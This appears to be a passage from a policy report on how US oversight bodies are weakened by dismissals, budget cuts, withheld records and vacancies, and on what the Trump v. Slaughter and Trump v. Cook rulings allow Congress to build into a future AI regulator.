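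The rule leaves GAO free to audit, publish, give legal opinions and recommend, but its power to enforce anything is doubtful. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the Comptroller General may by law sue the executive to release impounded money, and that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested nobody else may be able to. GAO has not sued the Trump administration, despite requests from members of both parties. The only Comptroller General to bring such a case was Elmer Staats, in 1975, and the government released the money before the court ruled. A judge today might decide that forcing the executive to spend is itself executive work. If Ueland is confirmed, he would decide whether to sue his former office.

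GAO has trouble enforcing even its right to information. In 2002 Walker sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy policy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case because neither Walker nor Congress had suffered an injury that a court could remedy. The judge also noted that no committee had subpoenaed the records. GAO did not appeal.

Under *Bowsher*, Congress could create its own auditor of AI developers and government AI projects, with wide powers to examine them and publish its findings, but it could not let that auditor license a model or stop its release. An AI safety regulator with the power to do either would have to be part of the executive branch, where the law on the President's removal power applies.

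### Shira Perlmutter's dismissal

The US Copyright Office falls between these categories. It is part of the Library of Congress, a legislative body, and it advises Congress on copyright, but it also registers copyrights and makes rules. The President appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office.

Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The next day, the Copyright Office, led by Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, released a draft report on training AI with copyrighted works. The draft concluded that some training would be lawful without permission, but that some commercial uses would not, especially when the model's output competed with the original works. SCOTUSblog reports that the White House personnel office emailed Perlmutter on 10 May to say she had lost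 her job, "effective immediately". Trump named Todd Blanche, then the Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian, and Blanche purported to install a new Register.

Perlmutter sued on 22 May. She argued that only a lawful Librarian could dismiss her, and that the law on temporary appointments in executive agencies did not let Trump put Blanche in charge of a legislative one. Judge Timothy Kelly refused to reinstate her while the case continued, because he saw no irreparable harm, the same obstacle that defeated the dismissed IGs. On 10 September 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by two votes to one and ordered the government not to interfere with her work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* lists the features that the court thought made her case extraordinary:

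- Perlmutter alleged that the President had removed a legislative official because he disagreed with her advice to Congress.
- The removal was probably unlawful.
- She did not seem to exercise substantial executive power.

Advising Congress therefore helped Perlmutter but not the IGs, who lost two weeks later. The difference seems to be that her office is in the legislative branch. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, rejected that premise. He considered copyright regulation "squarely a component of the executive branch", according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*.

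Perlmutter's lawsuit is ongoing, and a temporary order protects her from removal while the appeal lasts. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Court deferred the request until it had decided *Trump v. Slaughter* and a second dismissal case, *Trump v. Cook*, then refused it on 30 June 2026, adding that this was "not a ruling on the merits" (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, 2026). *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing* (Robertson, 2026) reports that she was still running the office at the start of September. In October the administration again asked the appeals court to let it remove her.

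Even if Perlmutter wins, she might not stay in office for long. Reid (2026), in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, points out that no law has ever limited the President's power over the Librarian or the Librarian's power over the Register. A new Senate-confirmed Librarian could lawfully replace her on the first day. Reid also expects *Slaughter* to weaken the claim that the Copyright Office is not executive, because the Court counted rulemaking among executive functions. He concludes that the office's independence has always come from presidents choosing to leave it alone.

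Congress may settle the matter in the President's favour. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee. A Techdirt article criticised the bill for making the office more political.

### When does reporting to the legislature work?

The first requirement is a group of legislators with the will and the power to act. In 2019 Democrats controlled the House and could issue subpoenas, so Atkinson's letter had consequences within days. The Republican Senate supported the complaint's release, which did it little political harm, but acquitted Trump and then did not prevent Atkinson's removal. In 2025 the President's party controlled both houses, and Congress did not penalize the mass dismissal of IGs. Without political interest, even an excellent report can fail to produce any action. At the committee's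 meeting on Ueland, Paul praised GAO's work and blamed Congress for not acting on its recommendations.

The law can give the legislative minority some power to act on a watchdog's reports, whichever party holds the majority. Britain reserves the chair of the Public Accounts Committee for the opposition, so the person in charge of the hearings has a motive to read critical reports. Senior civil servants must answer questions about the auditor's findings, and the government normally replies to the committee's recommendations within about two months. A US equivalent would let the senior minority member of a committee demand a hearing on any watchdog report.

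Legislators also need staff who are cleared to read secret material and able to understand it. The US intelligence committees have had such staff since the 1970s, so in 2019 the executive could not plausibly argue that Congress had no safe place to receive the complaint. Before filing, the whistleblower had approached an aide to Schiff's committee, who advised him to find a lawyer and go to the IG. But Schiff's denial that the committee had spoken with the whistleblower let Trump's allies allege that Democrats had arranged the complaint. Staff who handle reports on what an AI model can do in cyberattacks or weapons design would need technical expertise as well as security clearances. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a committee without technical staff would have to rely on the agency or the company to explain the findings.

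Finally, the executive must not control publication. GAO and the British auditor publish their own reports, so presidents and ministers can't hold back findings they dispute. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, by contrast, must send its reports to the Prime Minister before publishing them and leave out anything the Prime Minister judges harmful to the secret work of the bodies it oversees. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in British politics on 17 October 2019. Johnson had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved in early November for the December election, and he cleared it the day after he won. The committee then had no members until July 2020, when it published the report, nine months after sending it to him.

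## How can a watchdog be weakened without being fired?

A government can weaken a watchdog without firing anyone by cutting its budget, driving away its staff, withholding records or leaving its top job empty. These methods are often politically safer than a dismissal, because budget cuts, resignations, legal reviews of documents and slow nominations can all pass for ordinary management. US law limits all four methods, but mostly by making sure that Congress hears about the problem, so these limits have the same weakness as the notice rule for dismissals.

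### Budget requests and cuts

The money for a US inspector general (IG) depends on three decisions:

1. **Request.** The IG sends an estimate to the agency head, who sends a proposal to the President, who asks Congress for an amount.
2. **Appropriation.** Congress sets the amount by law.
3. **Apportionment.** OMB, the White House budget office, releases the money, often one quarter at a time.

At the first stage, the main protection is disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the President's budget to show each inspector general's (IG's) original request alongside the President's. The budget must also include the IG's comments if the IG concludes that the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work.

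The Transportation Department's IG office used this right for fiscal 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Estimates* shows that the office asked for $116.5 million and the department approved the full amount, but OMB allowed only $104.8 million. The office warned Congress that the cut would substantially inhibit its work. Legislators therefore know who made the cut, but they don't have to reverse it. An IG whom the President can dismiss at will may also prefer not to complain.

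*Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper's analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, reports that the President's budget would give cabinet departments' inspectors general (IGs) an average of 12% less in fiscal 2027 than in 2024. The IGs at Justice and Interior would each lose 28%. Interior's would be left with $48.5 million (Department of the Interior, 2026). Piper lists small cuts at three departments, Health and Human Services (2%), State (4%) and Defense (6%). Trump had recently appointed the IGs at Health and Human Services and Defense. This suggests that his appointees may have been spared larger cuts, but three departments are too few to establish a pattern.

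Congress has mostly resisted such cuts. Piper found that Congress had not let average funding for these offices fall since 2024, although the administration had asked for reductions before. Some offices still lost funding. Transportation's IG received $113.0 million for 2026, down from $116.5 million. House Appropriations Committee Democrats complained that a House spending bill for 2026 cut numerous IG offices. For fiscal 2027, the House and Senate each passed a stopgap bill that would hold agencies covered by the Interior spending bill at their 2026 levels, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* notes that the President reportedly listed the Interior IG's operations as a possible exception.

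### What a 28% cut would do to a small AI regulator

A 28% budget cut can mean a proportionally much larger cut in staff if an office has high fixed costs. Suppose an AI safety regulator has a budget of $20 million a year. It spends $6 million on secure premises, computing contracts and other costs that it cannot reduce quickly. The remaining $14 million pays for 56 specialists at $250,000 each, including benefits.

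A 28% cut to the regulator's $20 million budget removes $5.6 million. After $6 million in fixed costs, the regulator has $8.4 million left for staff, enough for 33 specialists instead of 56, a loss of 41%. If the law also requires inspections that take up 20 people's time, the number free to investigate anything else falls from 36 to 13, or by almost two-thirds. Severance pay would make the first year worse.

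When a watchdog's budget is cut, the share of staff it loses is roughly the percentage cut divided by the share of the budget that is not fixed. With fixed costs at 10% of the budget, a 28% cut would remove about 31% of the staff, and with fixed costs at 50% it would remove 56%. A traditional audit office's fixed costs are near 10%. The Transportation Department's inspector general spends about 8% of its budget on rent and shared departmental services, and it expects a 7% cut from its 2026 funding to eliminate 7% of its posts. An AI regulator that buys its own computing power to test models could have fixed costs closer to 50%, unless it could cancel those contracts or borrow another body's equipment.

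### Withholding money that Congress has approved

An agency may not spend money that OMB has not apportioned, and an official who does so risks discipline or even prosecution. Congress created apportionment to stop agencies from running out of money before the end of the year. OMB may hold money in reserve only for contingencies, for savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where a law specifically allows it. In 1974 Congress deleted a broader ground, "other developments", to stop presidents from using it to withhold money for policy reasons.

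The council of inspectors general, CIGIE, seemed well protected against budget pressure. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* planned for $22.5 million, with only $1.85 million from a direct appropriation and the rest from inspector general offices and training fees. The money goes into a fund that does not expire at the end of the year, so CIGIE could have stayed open through the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025.

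But CIGIE still needed OMB to release the money. On 26 September, OMB staff told the council that they had made a "policy decision" to release none of it for the coming year, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). That decision caused the 48-day closure. The administration justified the decision by calling IGs corrupt, but the closure took down the only online form made for reporting IG misconduct.

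Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), objected within days. They wrote to OMB that Congress had already provided the money, and asked why OMB could not review CIGIE's work while the council stayed open. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) reported that OMB released nearly $4.3 million on 18 November, to last until 30 January. In previous years OMB had released at least $18 million at the start of the year.

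OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, a public record of these releases, shows that OMB later added $3.1 million for the second quarter and put off $22.1 million, three-quarters of the fund, until fiscal 2027. Releasing money in small amounts lets OMB apply pressure every few months and makes it hard for CIGIE to plan a year of training courses.

Three advocacy groups sued over the withholding in December 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists the case as ongoing. The Impoundment Control Act also limits what a president may withhold. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that a president who wants to cancel funding for policy reasons must ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress does not agree within 45 days of continuous session. A president may propose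 to delay spending, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year.

Outsiders can enforce these limits only if they can see what money OMB has released. OMB took its apportionment records offline in 2025, and a court ordered it to publish them again. It then put legally binding restrictions in unpublished spending plans that it mentioned only in footnotes. CREW found this in at least 131 of 2,245 documents, according to Washington Technology's *Court orders OMB to publish more info about how federal funding is* (2026). The judge ordered OMB to publish the plans too.

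### Funding outside annual appropriations

A watchdog can avoid the annual budget contest if its funding does not need a yearly vote by the legislature. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its director asks for what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal cap, and the Fed must pay.

Payday lenders argued that this violated the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it.

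The arrangement protected the CFPB from an unfriendly Congress, but only if its director wanted the money. Vought, the budget director, became its acting head in February 2025 and declined to ask the Fed for more. In July Congress reduced the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The Justice Department then argued that the Fed could pay the CFPB only out of profits, and the Fed had been running losses. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this theory, partly because the bureau had long requested funds even when the Fed was losing money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*.

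The dispute over money is part of a larger lawsuit. *En Banc Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (Gupta, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), filed for a federal employees' union and others, argues that the administration decided to shut the bureau down and that courts may review that decision. The full federal appeals court in Washington scheduled the argument for 24 February 2026. A law for an AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by making the payments automatic, so that a hostile head could not cut off the office's funding by not requesting it.

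Before Canada reformed the office, its Parliamentary Budget Officer, who estimates what government plans will cost, had no formal protection against budget cuts. Kevin Page, who became the first holder of the post in 2008, worked inside the Library of Parliament, depended on it for his budget and served at the government's pleasure. That October, during an election campaign, he published an estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan. For the following year he received about C$1.8 million instead of the C$2.7 million he had expected. Nobody proved that the report was the reason, and Parliament later restored the money.

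A 2017 law made the Budget Officer an independent officer of Parliament with a separate office and a seven-year term. The government can now remove the officer only for cause and at the request of both houses. The officer sends a budget estimate to the Speakers of both houses, who pass it to the government to put before Parliament. The office's budget grew from under C$3 million to about C$7 million, though part of the increase paid for new work, such as estimating the cost of election promises.

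The reform did not solve vacancies. When Yves Giroux's term ended in September 2025, the government had no permanent successor ready and appointed Jason Jacques for six months. Jacques still criticised the public finances bluntly, but a more cautious person who hoped for the permanent job might not have done so.

### Do industry fees bring capture?

A regulator's independence depends more on who sets its budget than on who pays for it. Many regulators charge the companies they oversee, but politicians may still control how much they spend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers nearly all of its costs from the companies it licenses, yet Congress decides its spending limit each year.

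The clearest evidence of capture comes from banking, where US banks could change regulators by changing their charters. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that collapsed in 2008, supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had identified hundreds of serious problems at the bank over five years but done little to make it fix them. Congress abolished the regulator in 2010. The economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela used the structure of bank fee schedules to separate the effect of fees from the effect of bank size, and found that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid more.

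The evidence on whether industry fees weaken drug regulation is mixed. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Reviews became much faster. Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had not clearly risen. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data, but Carpenter and his colleagues still found the pattern after correcting the data. If they are right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the fees, and a regulator could charge fees without accepting such terms.

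Fees for a regulator of frontier AI developers would be closer to the banking case, because a few companies would pay most of the fees and could threaten to move their work abroad. The risk would be smaller if the law set the levy, made every developer selling in the country pay it, and barred companies from negotiating it.

### Staff

The executive branch can shrink a watchdog's staff without a budget cut from Congress by freezing hiring, paying people to resign, or leaving posts empty. Piper points out that the administration could reach its staffing targets for inspector general (IG) offices this way even if Congress kept their funding the same. FedScoop reports that IG offices have lost nearly 1,500 people since 2024.

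The Social Security Administration's IG office lost about 14% of its staff in the first six months of Trump's second term. Some auditors and investigators left, and others moved to local offices to process benefit claims, according to *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues, 2025). (Dorgelo worked at OMB under Joe Biden.) Headcounts can also hide a loss of experience, since early retirement is open only to older employees. The Education Department's IG office told congressional staff that it had lost several senior auditors and had its fewest auditors in decades, according to a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025).

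Replacing one important person can also weaken an office. The same letter describes how, in 2025, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, placed a senior adviser in the office of the intelligence agencies' IG. The adviser attended the IG's meetings but reported to Gabbard. Gabbard's office also put the IG's acting general counsel on leave while the lawyer was trying to resolve disputes about the IG's independence.

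Inspectors general (IGs) have some control over staffing because they can hire their own employees. The law also treats each IG's office as a separate agency, headed by the IG, for buyouts and early retirement. This makes it harder for a department to pay the IG's auditors to leave, but it gives little protection against a government-wide hiring freeze or resignation offer. An IG also can't make frightened employees stay.

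The law against withholding money is not much help either. In March 2025 the Homeland Security Department announced mass layoffs at three internal oversight offices, including its civil rights office. GAO found that these layoffs were not an illegal impoundment, according to Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster*. An agency may save money through layoffs as long as it spends the savings on other permitted uses. GAO had to decide from public information because the department did not answer its request for apportionment data. Congress could close this gap by setting a minimum staff level in the law that funds an oversight office.

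### Information

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave IGs access to "all records" of their agencies, and for three decades the Justice Department read those words literally. In 2010, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, began to object to giving the department's IG grand jury evidence, wiretap intercepts and consumer credit reports. Other laws restrict who may see such material, and the lawyers argued that those restrictions applied to the IG. The FBI began to check files before handing them over.

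The Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General then gave permission case by case. Michael Horowitz, the department's inspector general from 2012, kept getting it, but he objected that an independent investigator should not need permission from the leaders of the department he is investigating. The checks also delayed his work.

On 20 July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the department's inspector general (IG) could see the protected material in most cases, such as reviews of how the department ran criminal investigations. In other cases, it said, the general words "all records" did not override specific limits in other laws. Congress had recently barred the department from spending money to deny its IG access to records, but the office thought this wording was also not clear enough to override those limits. The same reasoning could apply to any IG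 whose agency held protected records, and Commerce Department lawyers soon used it to refuse records to their own IG.

Congress reversed the opinion in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. IGs now have access to their agencies' records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions IGs and limits their access. For grand jury evidence, the Attorney General has 15 days to decide on a request, may refuse on listed grounds such as a threat to a prosecution, and must explain a refusal to Congress within 30 days. The Justice Department's IG is exempt from this procedure.

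The 2016 law settled what IGs may see but gave them no way to force an agency to comply. IGs can subpoena companies but not federal agencies. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the IG must report the refusal to the agency head, who may have ordered it, and can then tell Congress.

This achieved little at the Education Department in 2025. The department withheld documents that it called deliberative or related to litigation, although the Act has no exception for either. According to the House Democrats' letter, it also cancelled the IG office's interviews with its staff and insisted that its lawyers attend any future ones. On 1 July, more than five weeks after complaining to Congress, the IG office still did not have everything it had asked for. Dorgelo and colleagues report that OMB, the White House budget office, also told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all" with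 GAO.

A firm deadline and a quick route to a judge would probably help IGs more than a wider right of access. But courts may be reluctant to let one part of the executive branch sue another, a problem that a regulator seeking records from a private company would not have.

### Vacancy

A president can keep an IG's post empty by not nominating anyone. Piper reports that 32% of the Senate-confirmed IG posts were vacant when Trump returned to office, and more than 70% by the time of the 2027 budget request. But long vacancies are an old problem. In 2018 GAO reported that 53 of 64 IG posts had been vacant at some point between fiscal years 2007 and 2016, with each post's vacancies totaling between two weeks and six years. The State Department had no permanent IG for more than five years, from 2008 to 2013, and Mary Kendall led the Interior Department's IG office in an acting role for about ten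 years.

The risk to an office's independence depends on where the acting IG worked before and hopes to work next. GAO criticised the State Department for using career diplomats as acting IGs, because they might later return to work for the managers whose programmes they had audited.

An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job may try to please the department's leaders. Charles Edwards, acting inspector general at Homeland Security from 2011 to 2013, hoped for the nomination. A bipartisan Senate inquiry found in 2014 that he had socialised with senior department officials and altered or delayed reports to accommodate them.

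More recently, a whistleblower alleged that the acting IG at Social Security had an informal policy of not contradicting or criticising DOGE. Dorgelo and colleagues suspect that other acting IGs avoided sensitive subjects too, because IGs published few investigations of the administration in its first nine months. This is weak evidence, since a thorough investigation can easily take longer than nine months. At least one acting IG, René Rocque, did speak up, by complaining to Congress about the Education Department.

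US law limits how long an acting official can fill most Senate-confirmed jobs, usually to 210 days. After that, only the agency head may carry out the duties that the law reserves for the post. Congress exempted inspectors general from this restriction because it would have given their powers to the agency heads they oversee. The exemption is sensible, but it also removes a reason for the President to nominate someone.

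The 2022 law that restricted who may serve as an acting IG also requires the President to tell Congress why there is still no nominee after 210 days and to give a target date for a nomination. A stronger rule would let an IG whose fixed term had ended stay until the Senate confirmed a successor, which would give a president who disliked the IG a reason to nominate someone quickly. This rule would not help after a dismissal, because the confirmed IG would already be gone.

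## Which protections can US federal law still give after Trump v. Slaughter?

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, Congress can no longer stop the President from dismissing the head of a federal agency that makes and enforces rules. Congress can still set a commission's quorum and employ its own investigators. It is unsettled whether Congress can require the President to wait or give reasons before dismissing an official.

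### Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and at most three may belong to the same party. By statute, the President may dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, as outgoing chairs usually do, which left two members from each party. In March, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the grounds for removal listed in the statute.

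Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to let her return. The judge had little choice, because the Supreme Court had upheld the same clause for the same agency in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took over the case. Its final ruling came 15 months after the dismissal, which is more than a sixth of a full term. Even if Slaughter had won, she would have spent most of those months out of office.

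### Why the majority sided with the President

Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority's argument on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires that President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No President can do this alone, so Congress creates offices whose holders use the President's power. If the President could not dismiss them, they could use that power against the President's wishes, and voters would not know whom to blame for the result. Roberts concluded that the President must be able to dismiss them at will.

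The Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment, so Roberts also relied on history. In 1789 the first Congress debated who could dismiss the head of a department, and passed laws on the assumption that the President could. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Court struck down a law that required the President to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster.

*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided *Myers* by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" instead of executive. Roberts called this an "almost fictional view" of the agency. All that survived of the case, he wrote, was the point that a body with no executive power need not answer to the President. The Court overruled the rest. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive:

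- making rules that bind companies
- investigating companies and deciding cases against them inside the agency
- suing companies in federal court

The Court did not define the limits of executive power, because the FTC's powers clearly fell within them. Roberts left the Federal Reserve and specialist courts such as the Tax Court out of the ruling. He also noted that earlier cases had treated some powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as assisting Congress.

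He said almost nothing about inferior officers, who work under another official below the President. Principal officers, such as FTC commissioners and Cabinet secretaries, have no superior except the President. The law firm Jones Day's guide to the ruling, *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), concludes that the decision makes it possible to argue that the President may also dismiss inferior officers and ordinary civil servants.

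### The cases that led here

| Case | Official | Limit on dismissal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Myers* (1926) | Postmaster | Senate's consent | Struck down |
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | FTC commissioner | For cause | Upheld; overruled in 2026 |
| *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) | Independent counsel, an inferior officer who investigated senior officials | For cause | Upheld; not overruled, but open to question |
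| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Members of the board that oversees company auditors | Two layers of for-cause protection | Struck down |
| *Seila Law* (2020) | Single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | For cause | Struck down |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | FTC commissioner | For cause | Struck down |

The law changed gradually, and the last step was not obvious until late. In *Seila Law* in 2020, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau by putting a commission in charge of it. Anyone designing an AI regulator that year could reasonably have taken that as advice, but Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* closed off the option six years later.

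### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the question of removal protection to Congress and the President. In her view, Congress's constitutional power to create offices includes setting reasonable terms for the people who fill them. She pointed out that Parliament often limited the English Crown's power to dismiss officials. The Americans who wrote the Constitution had just rebelled against the Crown, so she thought it unlikely that they silently gave the President more power than the king had.

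Sotomayor argues that in 1789 the first Congress decided only that the President could dismiss officials without the Senate's consent, and that it never voted on whether a law could limit the grounds for dismissal. Roberts replies that the two questions are the same, because if the President's removal power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot reduce it. Sotomayor seems to be right about what Congress voted on, and she cites scholars who agree with her on this even though they broadly support the majority's position. But the majority's argument from the structure of Article II could survive without the evidence from 1789.

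Her argument from practice is also strong. In 1887 Congress created its first commission whose members could be removed only for cause, to regulate the railways. It has since created dozens more, with the agreement of over a dozen presidents. Roberts answered that a popular arrangement can still be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, even though nearly 300 statutory provisions contained one.

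The justices also disagreed about what independence achieves. Roberts wrote that a commission free from the President is not free from politics, and often just becomes more obedient to Congress. Sotomayor accepted that officials should be accountable, but thought Congress could weigh this against impartiality and continuity. Presidents already influenced commissions by naming their chairs and shaping their budgets. She warned that without removal protection, reserving seats for the other party means little, since a President can dismiss everyone in those seats, as Trump had done at the FTC.

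She thought the majority's reasoning had no clear limit. If every official who uses executive power must be part of a "chain of dependence" leading to the President, it is hard to see why inferior officers should be exempt. The government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that the reasoning applied to them. Her list of agencies now likely to lose their independence includes two natural models for an AI regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents.

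### Why Lisa Cook kept her job

On the same day, the Court ruled in favour of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had also tried to dismiss. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance regulator accused Cook on social media of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation and, within days, sent a letter dismissing her. No President had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

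A district judge ordered that Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) five Supreme Court justices left that order in place. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*.

Roberts based the constitutional part of the ruling on history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept them largely free of presidential control because the founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. He held that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition. The government had not disputed that the governors' protection from removal was constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that the question deserved "much more than a few paragraphs", given its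 "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

Cook won on a narrower point. The Court held that an official whose statute sets a fixed term and allows removal only for cause is entitled to notice and a chance to respond. It based this right on the Federal Reserve's statute, as courts understood such wording when Congress wrote it, and did not decide whether the Constitution also requires it. The process can be brief and entirely in writing. At a minimum, Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so.

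The Court also partly defined "cause". The government argued that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would qualify, while Cook wanted the stricter FTC list. Roberts rejected both and set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise, he reasoned, a President could use any past mistake as a pretext for removal, and every governor would vote knowing that. The lower courts still have to decide whether the accusations against Cook are true and whether they meet this standard.

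Cook also stayed in office while she sued. She had worked through the ten months since her dismissal, and the Court confirmed that judges may keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. Slaughter was out of office for most of her case, as were the inspectors general in *Storch v. Hegseth*. A valid for-cause clause therefore gives substantial protection. But Federal Reserve governors are so far the only senior executive officials whose removal protection the Court has upheld since overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

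### Five designs for an AI regulator

Before *Slaughter*, one popular idea for governing AI was an independent licensing agency. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a bipartisan framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley under which an "independent oversight body" would license AI developers. Suppose Congress now creates this body as a commission of five, with at most three members from one party. The commission can write safety rules, license the most capable models before release and fine developers who break the rules. Congress considers five ways to protect it from the President.

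| Design | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause clause for the commissioners | Barred | The President gets the powers that Congress meant to keep at a distance |
| 30 days' notice and written reasons | Unsettled | Little protection, even if valid |
| A body that only investigates and reports | Allowed if it works for Congress; unsettled inside the executive branch | It cannot stop a release |
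| Quorum or supermajority vote | Allowed, as the law stands | Deadlock |
| Protection copied from the Federal Reserve | Almost certainly barred | Years of litigation, and some risk to the Federal Reserve |

The for-cause clause fails because licensing, rule-making and fining all involve executing the law against private companies. The Court normally strikes out an unconstitutional removal clause and leaves the agency running. Including the clause anyway could therefore give the President control of strong licensing powers that Congress may have granted only because it trusted the clause. Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, warned in a separate opinion that such a shift of power is hard to reverse. Congress can grant a power by a simple majority, but a President is likely to veto a bill that takes it back, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both houses.

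Congress could provide that the licensing power ends if a court strikes down the removal-protection clause. That would stop a President from inheriting the power, but it would also give every developer a reason to challenge the clause, since a developer that won would no longer need a licence.

A for-cause clause has a better chance of surviving if it protects an official below the commissioners. The commission could appoint a chief of model testing, whom the commissioners could dismiss only for cause. The chief would be an inferior officer, and the Court has twice upheld limits on dismissing inferior officers, in 1886 and in *Morrison*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's description of this exception, which covers inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority".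 A chief who measures what models can do, but does not set the rules, might qualify. This arrangement would also avoid the double protection that the Court rejected in *Free Enterprise Fund*, because the President could dismiss the commissioners at will. But the President could keep replacing commissioners until a majority was willing to allege some cause against the chief.

A notice-and-reasons rule is legally safer than a for-cause clause because the President could still dismiss any commissioner for any reason, but nobody knows how much safer. The Court rejected Slaughter's argument that Congress may sometimes require a President to dismiss officers only "for certain causes and through certain processes". Roberts also quoted James Madison's view that Congress may not "diminish or modify" the removal power. A 30-day wait arguably modifies that power by keeping someone in office for a month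 against the President's wishes.

A duty to explain a dismissal afterwards would interfere less than a waiting period, since it would not keep anyone in office. Congress could therefore put the waiting period and the duty to give reasons in separate clauses, so that one might survive if a court struck down the other. *Storch v. Hegseth* may settle the question. *Cook* is unlikely to help, because the notice the Court required there came from a valid for-cause clause.

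The third design is an AI inspectorate in the legislative branch, without the power to license. *Bowsher v. Synar* already allowed such a body, and it is still legally secure because Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The inspectorate might not be able to sue a developer that refused access, because the Court treats the decision to sue as executive, so it could need a congressional committee to subpoena the developer.

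The same inspectorate would be much less secure inside the executive branch. Roberts left room for bodies that investigate and inform, but he also called investigative powers "quintessentially executive". Sotomayor expected that the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, would still lose its protection. Congress should not assume that an agency can keep its removal protection under *Slaughter* merely because it issues no orders.

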